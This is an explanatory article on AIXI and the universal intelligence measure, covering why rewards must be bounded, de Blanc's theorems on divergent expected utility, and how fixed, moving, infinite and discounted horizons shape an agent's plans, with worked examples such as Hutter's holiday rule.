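# Bounded rewards, horizons and discounting in AIXI and universal agents

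## What are AIXI and the universal intelligence measure, and where does reward enter?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal decision-making agent that has unlimited computing power but knows nothing about its environment, except that some computable process generates it. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000 by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes how an agent should plan when it knows the probabilities of outcomes, and Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction supplies probabilities when the agent does not know them. The universal intelligence measure, which Shane Legg and Hutter set out in 2007, uses the same ideas to score an agent by the reward it earns across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Both are incomputable, so nobody can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Researchers instead use them as a theoretical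 upper limit on machine intelligence and as a setting for proofs about what learning agents can achieve.

AIXI and the universal intelligence measure both depend on a sum of rewards, which may be infinite if the agent never stops collecting them. Infinite totals can't be used to choose between plans, because none is larger than another. Every version of the theory therefore restricts reward in some way. The choice of restriction determines whether a best policy exists, whether an agent can compute or learn it, and how the agent behaves.

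### The cycle of action and percept

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. At each time t, the agent chooses an action a_t from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward r_t. The record of actions and percepts before time t, a_1 e_1 … a_{t−1} e_{t−1}, is called the history and written h_{<t}.

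A policy π is a rule that chooses the next action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. The true environment, the one the agent faces, is written μ. Both rules may depend on the entire history. Much of the literature on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) assumes, more simply, that the latest observation contains everything relevant. Hutter does not assume this, so an action at step 3 may have its first effect at step 3 million. If the agent's situation is defined as its complete history, no situation occurs twice.

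The agent's goal enters only through the reward. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares this to training an animal, which cannot follow an explanation of its task but can learn from treats. The environment determines when rewards arrive, so specifying an environment also specifies a task. In the paper's Two Coins Game, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show in each round. The actions are 0, 1 and 2, and the observation is the result of the toss. If the guess is right, the player keeps the coins, together worth a dollar, and the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0. With fair coins, a guess of one head is right half the time and either other guess a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess one head. With biased coins, a policy that keeps count of the results and adapts may do better.

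### The universal mixture

An agent that knew μ could find its best action by calculation alone. AIXI has no such knowledge, so Hutter replaces μ with a weighted sum of every candidate. The weights come from Kolmogorov complexity, K: the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object on some fixed universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of flips. An environment also has a complexity K(ν), the length of the shortest program that picks out its rule. The universal mixture ξ is then

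ξ(e_1…e_t | a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν 2^{−K(ν)} · ν(e_1…e_t | a_1…a_t),

where ν(e_1…e_t | a_1…a_t) is the probability that environment ν responds with those percepts to those actions, and the sum covers all (semi)computable environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so 20 extra bits cut it to about a millionth. The weights add up to at most 1. No candidate has weight zero, and a complicated environment can overtake the simple ones once the evidence favours it.

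The probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, so ξ is a semimeasure but not a probability distribution. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that this happens because some programs stop producing percepts after finitely many steps, and no algorithm can filter out all such programs.

In 2003 Hutter wrote the mixture ξ as a sum over programs, each with weight 2 to the minus its length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that this form is equivalent to the sum over environments, although the two don't give exactly the same numbers. In either form, if μ is computable, the predictions of ξ approach those of μ as the history grows, but only for the actions the agent takes. The agent may permanently misjudge an action it never tries.

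### AIXI's choice rule

Suppose the agent has a lifetime m, a fixed final step after which rewards no longer count. At time t AIXI takes the action

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_t…e_m | h_{<t}, a_t…a_m).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the probability of a particular sequence of future percepts, given the history so far and a particular sequence of future actions. The bracket before it is the total reward along that sequence. Each Σ averages over percepts, which the agent does not control, and each max selects the best action at that step. The argmax at the front returns the action with the highest expected total reward.

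The order of the symbols matters because putting the maximum over a_{t+1} inside the sum over e_t lets the plan include a different second action for each percept that could follow the first.

A simplified version of the Two Coins Game shows the effect. Suppose two rounds are left and two candidates remain with equal weight, one in which the coins are fair and one in which they always land heads. A first guess of two heads is right with probability ½·¼ + ½·1 = 0.625, compared with 0.25 for one head and 0.125 for none. If two heads appear, the probability of the always-heads candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and repeating the guess has an expected reward of 0.85. If anything else appears, the coins must be fair, and the best guess changes to one head, with an expected reward of 0.5. The expected total reward is 0.625 + 0.625·0.85 + 0.375·0.5, or about 1.34. An agent that had to fix both guesses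 in advance could expect at most 1.25. AIXI performs this calculation over all programs instead of two candidates, and over all remaining steps instead of two.

Hutter uses chess to explain why the bracket contains the whole sum of future rewards. If reward comes only from winning a game, an agent that maximises only the next reward has nothing to guide it for most of the game and plays very badly. An agent that maximises its total reward over a period much longer than a game tries to win as many games as possible, as quickly as possible.

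Whoever writes down the rule must choose the reference machine, the sets of actions and percepts, and the horizon m. Hutter considered the machine and the sets unimportant so long as they are simple, and called the horizon the "only nontrivial dependence". The horizon does matter, but his later work with Leike showed that the reference machine also matters a great deal.

### Value with discounting

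A lifetime counts every reward in full up to step m and ignores the rest. Discounting is more gradual. It attaches a non-negative weight γ_k to the reward at each step k, and the weights must have a finite sum. Γ_t denotes the weight that remains from time t onwards, γ_t + γ_{t+1} + …. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h_{<t} is

V(π, ν | h_{<t}) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + … | h_{<t}],

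where E is the average over the futures that π and ν can produce together. V(π, ν), without a history, is the value at the start. When no weight remains, so that Γ_t is 0, the value is 0 by convention.

Dividing by Γ_t turns the sum into a weighted average of future rewards, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value does too at every time t. The division doesn't change which policy is best at time t, because Γ_t is the same for every policy, and Wyeth and Hutter omit the division. The discounted version of AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. A finite lifetime of m steps is the special case in which γ_k equals 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards.

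The most familiar weights are geometric, with γ_k = γ^k for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter use γ = 0.95 as an example. A reward of 0.7 then counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead.

### The universal intelligence measure

The value function covers one environment at a time. For a general score, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's values over a whole class E of environments, with the same weights as in the mixture:

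Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^{−K(μ)} · V(π, μ).

Here μ ranges over every environment in E instead of standing for a single true one. V(π, μ) is the expected sum of undiscounted rewards. This sum is finite because E contains only computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so Legg and Hutter don't need to choose a discount rate. Since the weights also add up to at most 1, the score cannot exceed 1.

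The weighting favours agents that do well across many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high value in the environment that represents chess, but that environment is fairly complex and so contributes little to the sum. Deep Blue would do badly in the many simpler environments. Legg and Hutter expect a crude learner, which records which actions have tended to bring reward after each observation, to score higher because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

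AIXI gets the highest Υ score by construction. A policy's value in a weighted mixture of environments equals the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments, so Υ(π) is the value of π in the mixture. AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises that value. Legg and Hutter arrived at Υ this way, starting from an ordering of policies that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that either definition captures intelligence. The result also requires AIXI and Υ to use the same reference machine, class of environments and way of totalling reward.

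Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's actions and intelligence score depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, they construct a machine whose short programs include an environment that gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from that policy. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from doing so, because it expects almost no reward if it deviates. When scored with an ordinary machine, it does about as well as the policy it copies, and its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Similarly, for any computable policy, there is a reference machine under which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, by contrast, changing the reference machine alters the error bounds only by a constant.

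### Three places for a limit

The definitions above impose finiteness at three separate points.

Bounds can apply to each single reward, to the number of steps that count, and to the total reward. Each reward r_t must lie in a fixed interval, usually from 0 to 1, because otherwise rewards could grow faster than any discount weights shrink. A lifetime m directly limits the number of steps that count. Discounting lets every step count and still bounds the total, since with rewards of at most 1 the weighted sum cannot exceed Γ_1. Legg and Hutter's condition on E also bounds the total, but it does so by restricting the environments, without changing how the agent weights time.

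The other limits are still needed when each single reward is bounded. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. Every reward stays within the interval, but the total grows without bound. This environment is about as simple as possible, so it has a large weight in the mixture. If Υ used plain totals and had no cap, this one term would give every agent an infinite score.

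Under a lifetime of 100, the same stream has a value of 100. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, its value is 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 19, or 20 if the weights start from 1. Dividing by Γ_1 gives 1 in both cases, because the result is a weighted average of rewards that all equal 1.

That kind of agreement holds only for constant streams. Legg and Hutter describe two agents. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and sticks with it. The second explores for 80 steps, earning an average of 0.2 per step, and then earns 1 on every step after that. The table lists their totals beside the stream of ones, assuming that the first agent earns 0.9 from the start.

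| What limits the sum | 1 at every step | Steady agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the interval for single rewards | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Lifetime of 100 | 100 | 90 | 36 |
| Lifetime of 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 936 |
| Geometric weights, γ = 0.95 | 19 | 17.1 | about 4.1 |

The exploring agent has the higher total reward after step 640. With γ = 0.95, its discounted total is much lower than its rival's, even though it earns more at every step after the eightieth. Its discounted total would be higher only if γ exceeded roughly 0.998. None of the three reward streams could occur in Legg and Hutter's class E, where rewards have to fade or stop. One environment in E pays 2^{−k} at step k if the agent's action differs from its previous one, and nothing otherwise, so total reward cannot exceed 1.

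The theory doesn't single out any row of the table as correct. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, still lists a time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions, along with a computable environment and Solomonoff's weights. The report says that for tasks without a fixed end, the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique optimal solution, and someone has to choose it. An AIXI with a lifetime of 100 and one with a lifetime of 1,000 may hold identical beliefs about the world but act differently from the first step when choosing between 0.9 now and 80 steps of exploration.

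## Why must each reward lie in a fixed interval?

In his 2003 paper, Hutter places four conditions on AIXI under the name "Finiteness". The set of percepts, the set of actions and the lifetime m are all finite, and every reward lies between 0 and some maximum r_max. He adds that many of his theorems still hold if one relaxes some of these conditions.

### What each condition does

The value of a plan is an average over possible percepts, and an average over infinitely many percepts can be infinite. For example, if an environment gives a reward of 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected reward, so the expected reward is infinite. A finite set of percepts prevents this because the average has finitely many terms. A bound on rewards also prevents it, because an average of numbers no larger than r_max cannot exceed r_max.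 Hutter notes that either condition is enough to make expectations exist, although some results need both.

If the set of percepts is finite, the rewards are already bounded, because each percept includes its reward and so there are only finitely many different rewards. The bound has to be assumed separately only when there are infinitely many percepts, as in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which keeps the sets of actions and observations finite but allows any real number from 0 to 1 as a reward.

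Having finitely many actions ensures that a best action exists. If the agent could choose among actions 1, 2, 3, … and action n earned 1 − 1/n, every action would be worse than the next, even though no reward exceeds 1.

A finite lifetime means m need not grow to infinity, where the total reward may have no limit. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to a whole history. They give an example of such a function for which an endless run leaves no best policy, because the agent should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step.

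The lower limit of 0 is there for AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. At every step, AIXItl runs all these programs. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will collect in the mixture ξ, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To exclude inflated estimates, AIXItl admits a program only if a proof of limited length shows that the program never overestimates its value.

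Such proofs are possible because an algorithm can approach the value from below when rewards are non-negative. As it runs more environment programs for longer, it finds more of the probability in ξ, and each addition can only raise the expected reward. If rewards could be negative, a later addition might lower the total, and an earlier estimate would then be too high. AIXItl also uses 0 as its estimate for any program that runs out of time, which is a safe underestimate only if no reward is negative.

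### How unbounded rewards break the universal mixture

AIXI averages over environments as well as over percepts, and the average over environments can be infinite even when the expected total reward in each environment is finite. Suppose a reward may be any whole number. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, let ν_k be the environment that gives a reward of 2^k at the first step, whatever the agent does, and no reward afterwards.

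A program for ν_k needs a fixed set of instructions, the same for every k, and a description of the number k. About 2·log₂ k bits are enough to describe k, so K(ν_k) is at most 2·log₂ k + c for some constant c. The weight of ν_k in the mixture is then at least 2^{−c}/k², and its contribution to the expected first reward is

2^{−K(ν_k)} · 2^k ≥ 2^{−c} · 2^k/k².

The factor 2^k/k² is about 10 for k = 10, about 2,600 for k = 20 and about 1.2 million for k = 30. The constant 2^{−c} may be tiny, but it is the same for every k, so the contributions grow without limit and their sum is infinite. Every action therefore has infinite expected reward, so AIXI's choice rule cannot rank them. If rewards can also be negative, environments that give a reward of −2^k contribute an infinite expected loss. The expectation is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

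Each ν_k has a finite maximum reward, but no single number bounds the rewards of all of them. The theory therefore needs the same fixed interval for every environment.

Rewards that grow more slowly don't avoid the problem. Let f(n) be the number of digits in n, and let environment n pay f(n) at the first step. A program needs only k to find the smallest n with at least 2^k digits. The environment with this n therefore has a weight of at least some constant divided by k², just like ν_k, and pays at least 2^k. The same search works for any computable f that grows without limit. Although 2^{−K(n)} tends to zero, it is relatively large at huge numbers with short descriptions, so no computable function that tends to zero stays above it for all large n.

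More experience doesn't make the agent's expected utility finite either. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes programs that contain the agent's entire past as a fixed list of observations. For each m, one such program reproduces the list and then simulates a long, happy human life f(m) times, where f grows far faster than any exponential function. The program fits every observation so far. Its length is a large constant C plus about log₂ m bits, so its weight is about 2^{−C}/m. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, these programs' contribution to expected utility is proportional to the sum of f(m)/m over all m, which is infinite. A longer past makes C larger but leaves the sum infinite.

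### De Blanc's theorems

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved more general versions of this result. The simplest is by de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, and concerns a single choice. The agent picks a whole number k, the environment returns a whole number h(k), and the agent receives utility U(h(k)). The agent has already tried finitely many inputs and knows the results. The theorem has three conditions:

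- The agent gives positive probability to every computable function h that fits the known results.
- There is a computable, positive lower bound on those probabilities, which one can work out from the program for h.
- The size of U, ignoring its sign, is at least that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input fails to converge. The expected utilities of a computable utility function therefore converge if and only if the function is bounded.

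De Blanc's proof uses a function B, where B(x) is the largest number that any of the first x programs outputs on input k, leaving out programs that never stop. For any computable function f, B(x) exceeds f(x) for infinitely many x. De Blanc turns each program into an environment that reproduces the known results and, on any other input, runs the program and returns an outcome whose utility is at least as large as the program's output. The probability of each such environment has a computable lower bound. Because B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often, infinitely many terms in the expected utility have size 1 or more, so the series cannot converge.

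A forum post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to refute the theorem. It listed possible worlds, giving world i probability 3/4^i and utility at most 2^i, so that the expected utility is at most 3. Commenters showed, and the post's writer agreed, that the attempt fails because the theorem's first condition requires the list to include every computable function that fits the data, even those with far larger utilities.

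One commenter there still thought the theorem was easy to oversell, because it relies on computing a minimum probability for a program before knowing whether the program is a working hypothesis. That is a fair description of the second condition, but AIXI satisfies it, because a program's length gives a lower bound on its weight and can be measured without running the program. Another commenter suggested dividing each hypothesis's probability by its utility. This would make the sum converge, but calculating the utility may never finish, so the new weights would not have the computable lower bound that AIXI's weights have.

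The 2007 model contains no sequence of steps. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) covers an agent that acts forever and has a utility function on infinite sequences of percepts. The conditions on the prior are similar. The utility function must be what de Blanc calls "computably unbounded from above". This means that there is a procedure that takes a finite string of percepts and sometimes returns a lower bound on the final utility, which holds however the string continues. The bounds it returns must have no upper limit. Under these conditions, after any history the agent has observed, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or +∞. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is undefined.

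For each number, this definition requires only that some finite string guarantee at least that much utility. Every other sequence may have low utility, so it is a misreading to object that the definition is too strong and assumes the conclusion by making utility grow to infinity along every sequence of events. A discounted sum of non-negative, unbounded rewards fits the definition, because one sufficiently large reward keeps the total above any given number whatever comes later.

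The definition also excludes rewards that can be both arbitrarily negative and arbitrarily positive. Later losses could then cancel any gain, so no finite string guarantees a gain and the 2009 theorem doesn't apply. The expected value is still undefined, as the environments with rewards of 2^k and −2^k show.

### Why discounting is not enough

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?*, one participant argued that the 2007 result no longer holds under discounting. Others correctly replied that the result concerns the environment's immediate response to one action, so time plays no part in it. The environments ν_k give their reward at the first step, where the discount weight γ_1 is the same for all of them. Discounting limits a sum over time, so it doesn't stop this sum from diverging over environments.

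Discounting can ensure that expected values exist if the maximum reward depends only on the time step. Suppose the reward at step t is between 0 and 2^t and its discount weight is 4^{−t}. The discounted total is then at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 in every environment, so its expected value exists. This is consistent with de Blanc's result because the utility of a whole sequence is bounded. Dividing each reward by 2^t and using weights of 2^{−t} gives the same totals with every reward between 0 and 1, so this case is equivalent to one with a fixed interval.

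De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the conclusion of his 2009 theorem. The agent could care about something other than its percepts, in which case whether its expected utility converges depends on the details. It could consider fewer environments, which would give up AIXI's universality. It could have an uncomputable utility function, and he suggests the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence as one that is unbounded but has a finite expected value. The expected value is finite under the steeply falling weights he uses as an illustration, 2^{−i} for the i-th program in a list, but infinite under AIXI's weights, because the sum of 2^{−K(n)}·K(n) over all n is infinite. Finally, the agent could have a bounded utility function, which he calls the simplest option.

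### A bound also limits how much the distant future matters

Even for an agent that knows its environment, bounded rewards have a second use. They guarantee that two plans which agree for long enough have nearly the same value. Lattimore and Hutter call this the Approximation Lemma and prove it for deterministic environments. Suppose that all rewards lie in [0, 1], and that policies π₁ and π₂ lead to the same actions and percepts for the next h steps, from t to t + h − 1. Then

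|V(π₁, μ | h_{<t}) − V(π₂, μ | h_{<t})| ≤ Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t.

The right-hand side is the share of the discount weight that remains after those h steps. To prove the inequality, write r_k and r′_k for the rewards of the two policies. The difference between their values is

(1/Γ_t) · [γ_t(r_t − r′_t) + γ_{t+1}(r_{t+1} − r′_{t+1}) + …].

The first h terms are zero because the rewards are identical. In every later term, both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. The remaining terms so add up to at most γ_{t+h} + γ_{t+h+1} + … = Γ_{t+h}, and dividing by Γ_t gives the result. In a random environment, the same argument works with expected rewards if the two policies choose their actions in the same way for the first h steps.

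With geometric weights the bound is γ^h. For γ = 0.95 and h = 100 it is about 0.006, so two plans that agree for a hundred steps differ in value by at most 0.6% of the full range. This guarantee fails if rewards are unbounded. If one plan earned a reward of a million at step 101, that reward alone would add about 296 to its value, while the first hundred steps together would add less than 1 if each of their rewards were at most 1.

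The lemma lets an agent plan over a finite number of steps and know how much reward it might lose by ignoring later ones. Lattimore and Hutter also use it in their proofs about learning. If a mistaken model of the environment makes the agent lose more than a given amount of reward, following the truly best policy for a fixed number of steps will reveal the mistake.

### Why the interval can be [0, 1]

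The endpoints 0 and 1 are a choice of units. If rewards lie between a and b, replacing each reward r with (r − a)/(b − a) moves them into [0, 1]. Since value is a weighted average of rewards, each policy's value V becomes (V − a)/(b − a), so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, if rewards range from −10 to 30, a reward of 10 becomes 0.5 and a value of 20 becomes 0.75.

The argument requires a and b to be the same in every environment and probabilities to add up to 1. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, as they can under a semimeasure such as ξ, multiplying all rewards by a positive number still doesn't change which policy is best, but adding a constant can, because the agent receives the constant only while percepts keep arriving.

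## What goes wrong with a fixed, a moving or an endless planning horizon?

Even when each reward is bounded, an agent needs a rule for how many future rewards to count. The simplest rules count every reward in full up to a fixed step, up to a step that moves ahead with the agent, or forever. Hutter discussed such rules in 2003 and was not fully satisfied with any of them. One of his examples, an agent that earns its holidays by working, is simple enough to test all three.

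Each day the agent either works, which brings no reward, or rests. A day of rest brings a reward of 1 if the agent has earned that day off, and 0 otherwise. Working √l days in a row earns l days off afterwards, so 2 days of work earn 4 days off and 10 days of work earn 100.

### A fixed lifetime

Suppose the agent knows the rule and will run for exactly m = 110 days. Its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for the remaining 100, which gives a total reward of 100. If it worked for only 9 days, it would earn 81 days of rest and could split the last 20 days into 4 of work and 16 of rest, for a total of 97. If it worked for 11 days, only 99 days would be left for rest. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 of rest gives a reward on only two days in three, or about 73 in total. In general, if m = s + s² for some whole number s, the best plan is to work for s days and then rest for s² days.

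A fixed lifetime gives the right answer when the designers know how long the agent will run. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) point out in *General Time Consistent Discounting* that the agent also has no reason to change its plan halfway, because the final step does not move.

Designers seldom know m, and Hutter observes that the time people are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it performs. An agent that plans for 110 days gets no reward if its owners switch it off after 10, and they might do so because they have seen no results. Overestimating m also reduces the total reward. An agent that plans for 10,100 days works for the first 100, so if it stops on day 110, its total reward is 10.

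Because every reward within the lifetime counts in full, the agent will also accept any delay up to day m for the slightest gain, which its users rarely want. A fixed lifetime is a drawback for theorists too, because results about learning usually describe what happens as t grows without limit, and here t can never exceed m.

### A horizon that moves with the agent

Designers can avoid choosing m by letting the agent always look h steps ahead of its current step. Chess programs often work this way, and estimate the value of the last position they search instead of looking further. Hutter (2006) notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that any such limit will be too short for some task. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

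A short horizon can also stop an agent from exploring. In another of Hutter's examples from 2003, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step. Each option has its own fixed loss of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely at the start. Suppose the agent tries 0 and its loss is 2. The expected loss from choosing 1 is 2.5, so an agent with h = 1 repeats 0 forever and never finds out whether 1 has a smaller loss.

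A longer horizon can lead the agent to try the unknown option, 1. If it tries 1 and then keeps to the option with the lower loss, its expected loss is 2.5 for the trial and ¼·1 + ¾·2 = 1.75 for each later step. The total over three steps is 6, the same as for repeating 0. Over four steps it is 7.75, compared with 8 for repeating 0, so an agent with h = 4 tries 1.

The end of the window also moves at every step, so the plan that was best yesterday may not be best today, however large h is. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with h = 2 that earns nothing, because the reward on offer is always slightly larger one step later and the agent always plans to take it at the next step. They add that such failures seem rare among game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

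The horizon can also lengthen as the agent ages. Hutter warns in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that planning at time t up to a time such as t² can lead to very poor performance. Under the holiday rule, for example, an agent that has worked for 9 days plans on day 10 up to day 100. If it starts its holiday now, it can rest for 81 days, then work for 3 of the last 10 days and rest for 7, for a total of 88 days of rest. It chooses to work on day 10 instead, because it can then rest from day 11 to day 100, for a total of 90.

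On day 11 the deadline has moved to day 121. The same comparison now gives 108 for starting the holiday and 110 for working another day, so the agent works again. Working one more day has the higher value on every later day too, so the agent never starts the holiday.

A deadline of 2t avoids this problem. After two days of work, the agent has earned a holiday that lasts until its deadline on day 6, so it rests on day 3. Hutter thought a horizon proportional to the agent's age might serve every practical need, but he was uncomfortable building a limit on foresight into the theory from the start.

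### Ever longer lifetimes

Letting the lifetime grow without limit would remove the arbitrary number m from AIXI. The total reward may then be infinite, so Hutter takes a limit of actions instead of totals. For a given history at time t, each m defines a set of actions that the agent would choose under lifetime m or any longer one. Raising m can only shrink this set and can never empty it. Because there are finitely many actions, the set must eventually stop shrinking. The remaining actions are those the agent would choose under arbitrarily long lifetimes, and the immortal agent takes any one of them.

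If the agent would choose 0 under every even lifetime and 1 under every odd one, both actions remain and it may take either. If only one action remains, all lifetimes beyond some point agree on it. The construction requires a finite number of actions, because if the agent chose action m under each lifetime m, no action would remain.

This procedure always yields an action, but the action may be a bad one. The table applies it to the holiday rule.

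| Lifetime in days | Days of work before the holiday | Total reward | Share of days with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| No end | all | 0 | 0% |

As the lifetime grows, the agent earns a reward on a larger share of its days, but the holiday starts later. For any given day, every sufficiently long lifetime has a best plan that includes working that day. If ties are broken in favour of work, work is the only action left in the set. The immortal agent therefore works every day, postpones its reward forever and earns 0, the worst possible result. Hutter's heading for this example, "Immortal agents are lazy", is odd because the agent never stops working.

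The agent in this example fails even though it knows the rule perfectly. AIXI would have to learn the rule by trying both actions, and it would soon do so because the simplest programs that fit its experience dominate the mixture ξ. It would then probably behave like the agent that already knew the rule, and fail in the same way.

The fault lies in the objective. Each day's work is part of an excellent plan for some long lifetime, but the agent never carries out the second half of any of these plans. Even with a very large m, the results are not close to those of the infinite case. Every lifetime in the table gives a good total, and a lifetime of a million days gives a nearly perfect one.

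### Average reward

Another measure of an endless run is its average reward per step, the limit of (r_t + … + r_m)/(m − t + 1) as m grows. This average cannot exceed 1, and endless work is correctly the worst policy by this measure. A much better policy is to work for 1 day and rest for 1, work for 2 and rest for 4, work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on. After ten rounds the agent has earned a reward on 87.5% of its days, after a hundred rounds on 98.5%, and the average tends to 1.

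The average also tends to 1 if the agent wastes its first million days and only then begins these rounds. No finite stretch of behaviour affects the limit, so the action on any one day makes no difference to the objective. An agent that decides afresh each day can therefore put off the first round for ever, even though no single delay lowers the limit it could still reach.

A refinement called the differential gain distinguishes policies with the same average reward by the total reward they collect above or below that average, so the million wasted days would count as a loss. Hutter accepts that this quantity may be infinite, since policies can still be ranked, but he objects that in general environments it may oscillate forever without converging.

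The plain average can oscillate too. Hutter's 2006 paper gives a reward stream of 1 one, 2 zeros, 4 ones, 8 zeros, 16 ones and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The average is ⅓ at the end of each run of zeros and close to ⅔ at the end of each run of ones. It never converges, because each new run is longer than all the earlier runs combined. Whether this stream is better or worse than a constant reward of ½ therefore depends on where the count stops.

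Average reward works well in more restricted settings. Hutter considers ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy visits every state infinitely often. Early mistakes then do no permanent damage. An agent with a lifetime of m can act at random for about m^{2/3} steps, estimate how the environment responds, and then follow the best policy for its estimates. The random phase takes up about m^{−1/3} of the lifetime, and errors in the estimates reduce the reward per step by a similar amount. Both losses shrink to zero as m grows, so the average reward approaches the best possible.

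This result concerns a series of agents with increasingly long lifetimes, each with its own policy, rather than one agent that improves with age. It also excludes most environments in AIXI's mixture, where one wrong action can do lasting harm. Discounting is an alternative to averaging, although Hutter proved in 2006 that the two agree in the long run if both limits exist and the discount weights never increase.

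### How much does the choice of lifetime matter?

In some tasks the choice of horizon hardly matters. Hutter shows that an agent that knows the probabilities and only has to predict the next symbol of a sequence makes the same predictions under every lifetime, provided its guesses do not affect the sequence. If the agent plays games of n moves each against a perfect opponent, any horizon of at least n moves leads to the same play. Both tasks divide into parts that have little or no influence on one another.

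The holiday rule is different, because today's reward may depend on work done arbitrarily long ago. Hutter suspected that this dependence caused the trouble. He conjectured that an infinite lifetime leads to correct behaviour in "weakly separable" environments, but gave no proof. He used that term loosely for several conditions under which the parts of a task do not interfere too much, so the conjecture has no exact boundary to test.

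He was also unsure how much the choice of lifetime matters. It might be of marginal importance as long as the lifetime m is very large and has a short description, such as 2^(2^16), or it might be a central problem for AIXI and for planning in general. His December 2000 paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, expresses the same doubt but also gives a reason to prefer long horizons. It argues that with a large enough horizon or a general enough prior, most problems of balancing exploration against immediate reward disappear. For example, the agent choosing between 0 and 1 explores once it looks four steps ahead.

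The holiday rule suggests that a very large m is not a safe default. An agent with a lifetime of 2^(2^16) days, a number with 19,729 digits, would eventually collect a reward on almost all of them. But it would first work for about 2^32,768 days, a number with 9,865 digits, so anyone watching it would see the same behaviour as from the immortal agent.

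## How far ahead does each discount sequence make an agent look?

An agent that discounts never reaches a step after which rewards stop counting, but its foresight still has a practical limit. By the Approximation Lemma, rewards from h steps ahead onwards can change the value of a plan by at most Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t, the share of the discount weight still left at that point. The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the smallest number of steps that brings this share down to ε:

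H_t(ε) = min{h : Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t ≤ ε}.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses this definition and shows that an agent planning only H_t(ε) steps ahead loses at most ε of the value. With ε = 0.05, the horizon covers at least 95% of the remaining weight.

In the 2011 paper by Lattimore and Hutter, the p in H_t(p) is the share of the weight that the horizon includes, while in Leike's definition ε is the share left out. With γ = 0.95, H_t(0.05) is 1 step in the 2011 paper and 59 in Leike's definition. The paper also omits the current step from its count, so its H_t(0.95), which uses the same 95% share as Leike's H_t(0.05), is 58 steps rather than 59.

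### Calculating the horizon

With a fixed lifetime m, every remaining step has the same weight and Γ_t = m − t + 1. The horizon is therefore 95% of the remaining steps, so it shrinks as the agent ages.

Geometric weights give Γ_t = γ^t/(1 − γ), so Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t = γ^h, which does not depend on the age t. This share falls to ε when h = ln ε/ln γ, which is 58.4 for γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05. Rounded up, the horizon is 59 steps at every age. Other measures of the horizon in the literature give different figures for the same agent. In 2006 Hutter set ε at ½, which gives 14 steps. Legg and Hutter use 1/(1 − γ), which gives 20 steps, although 36% of the weight lies beyond them.

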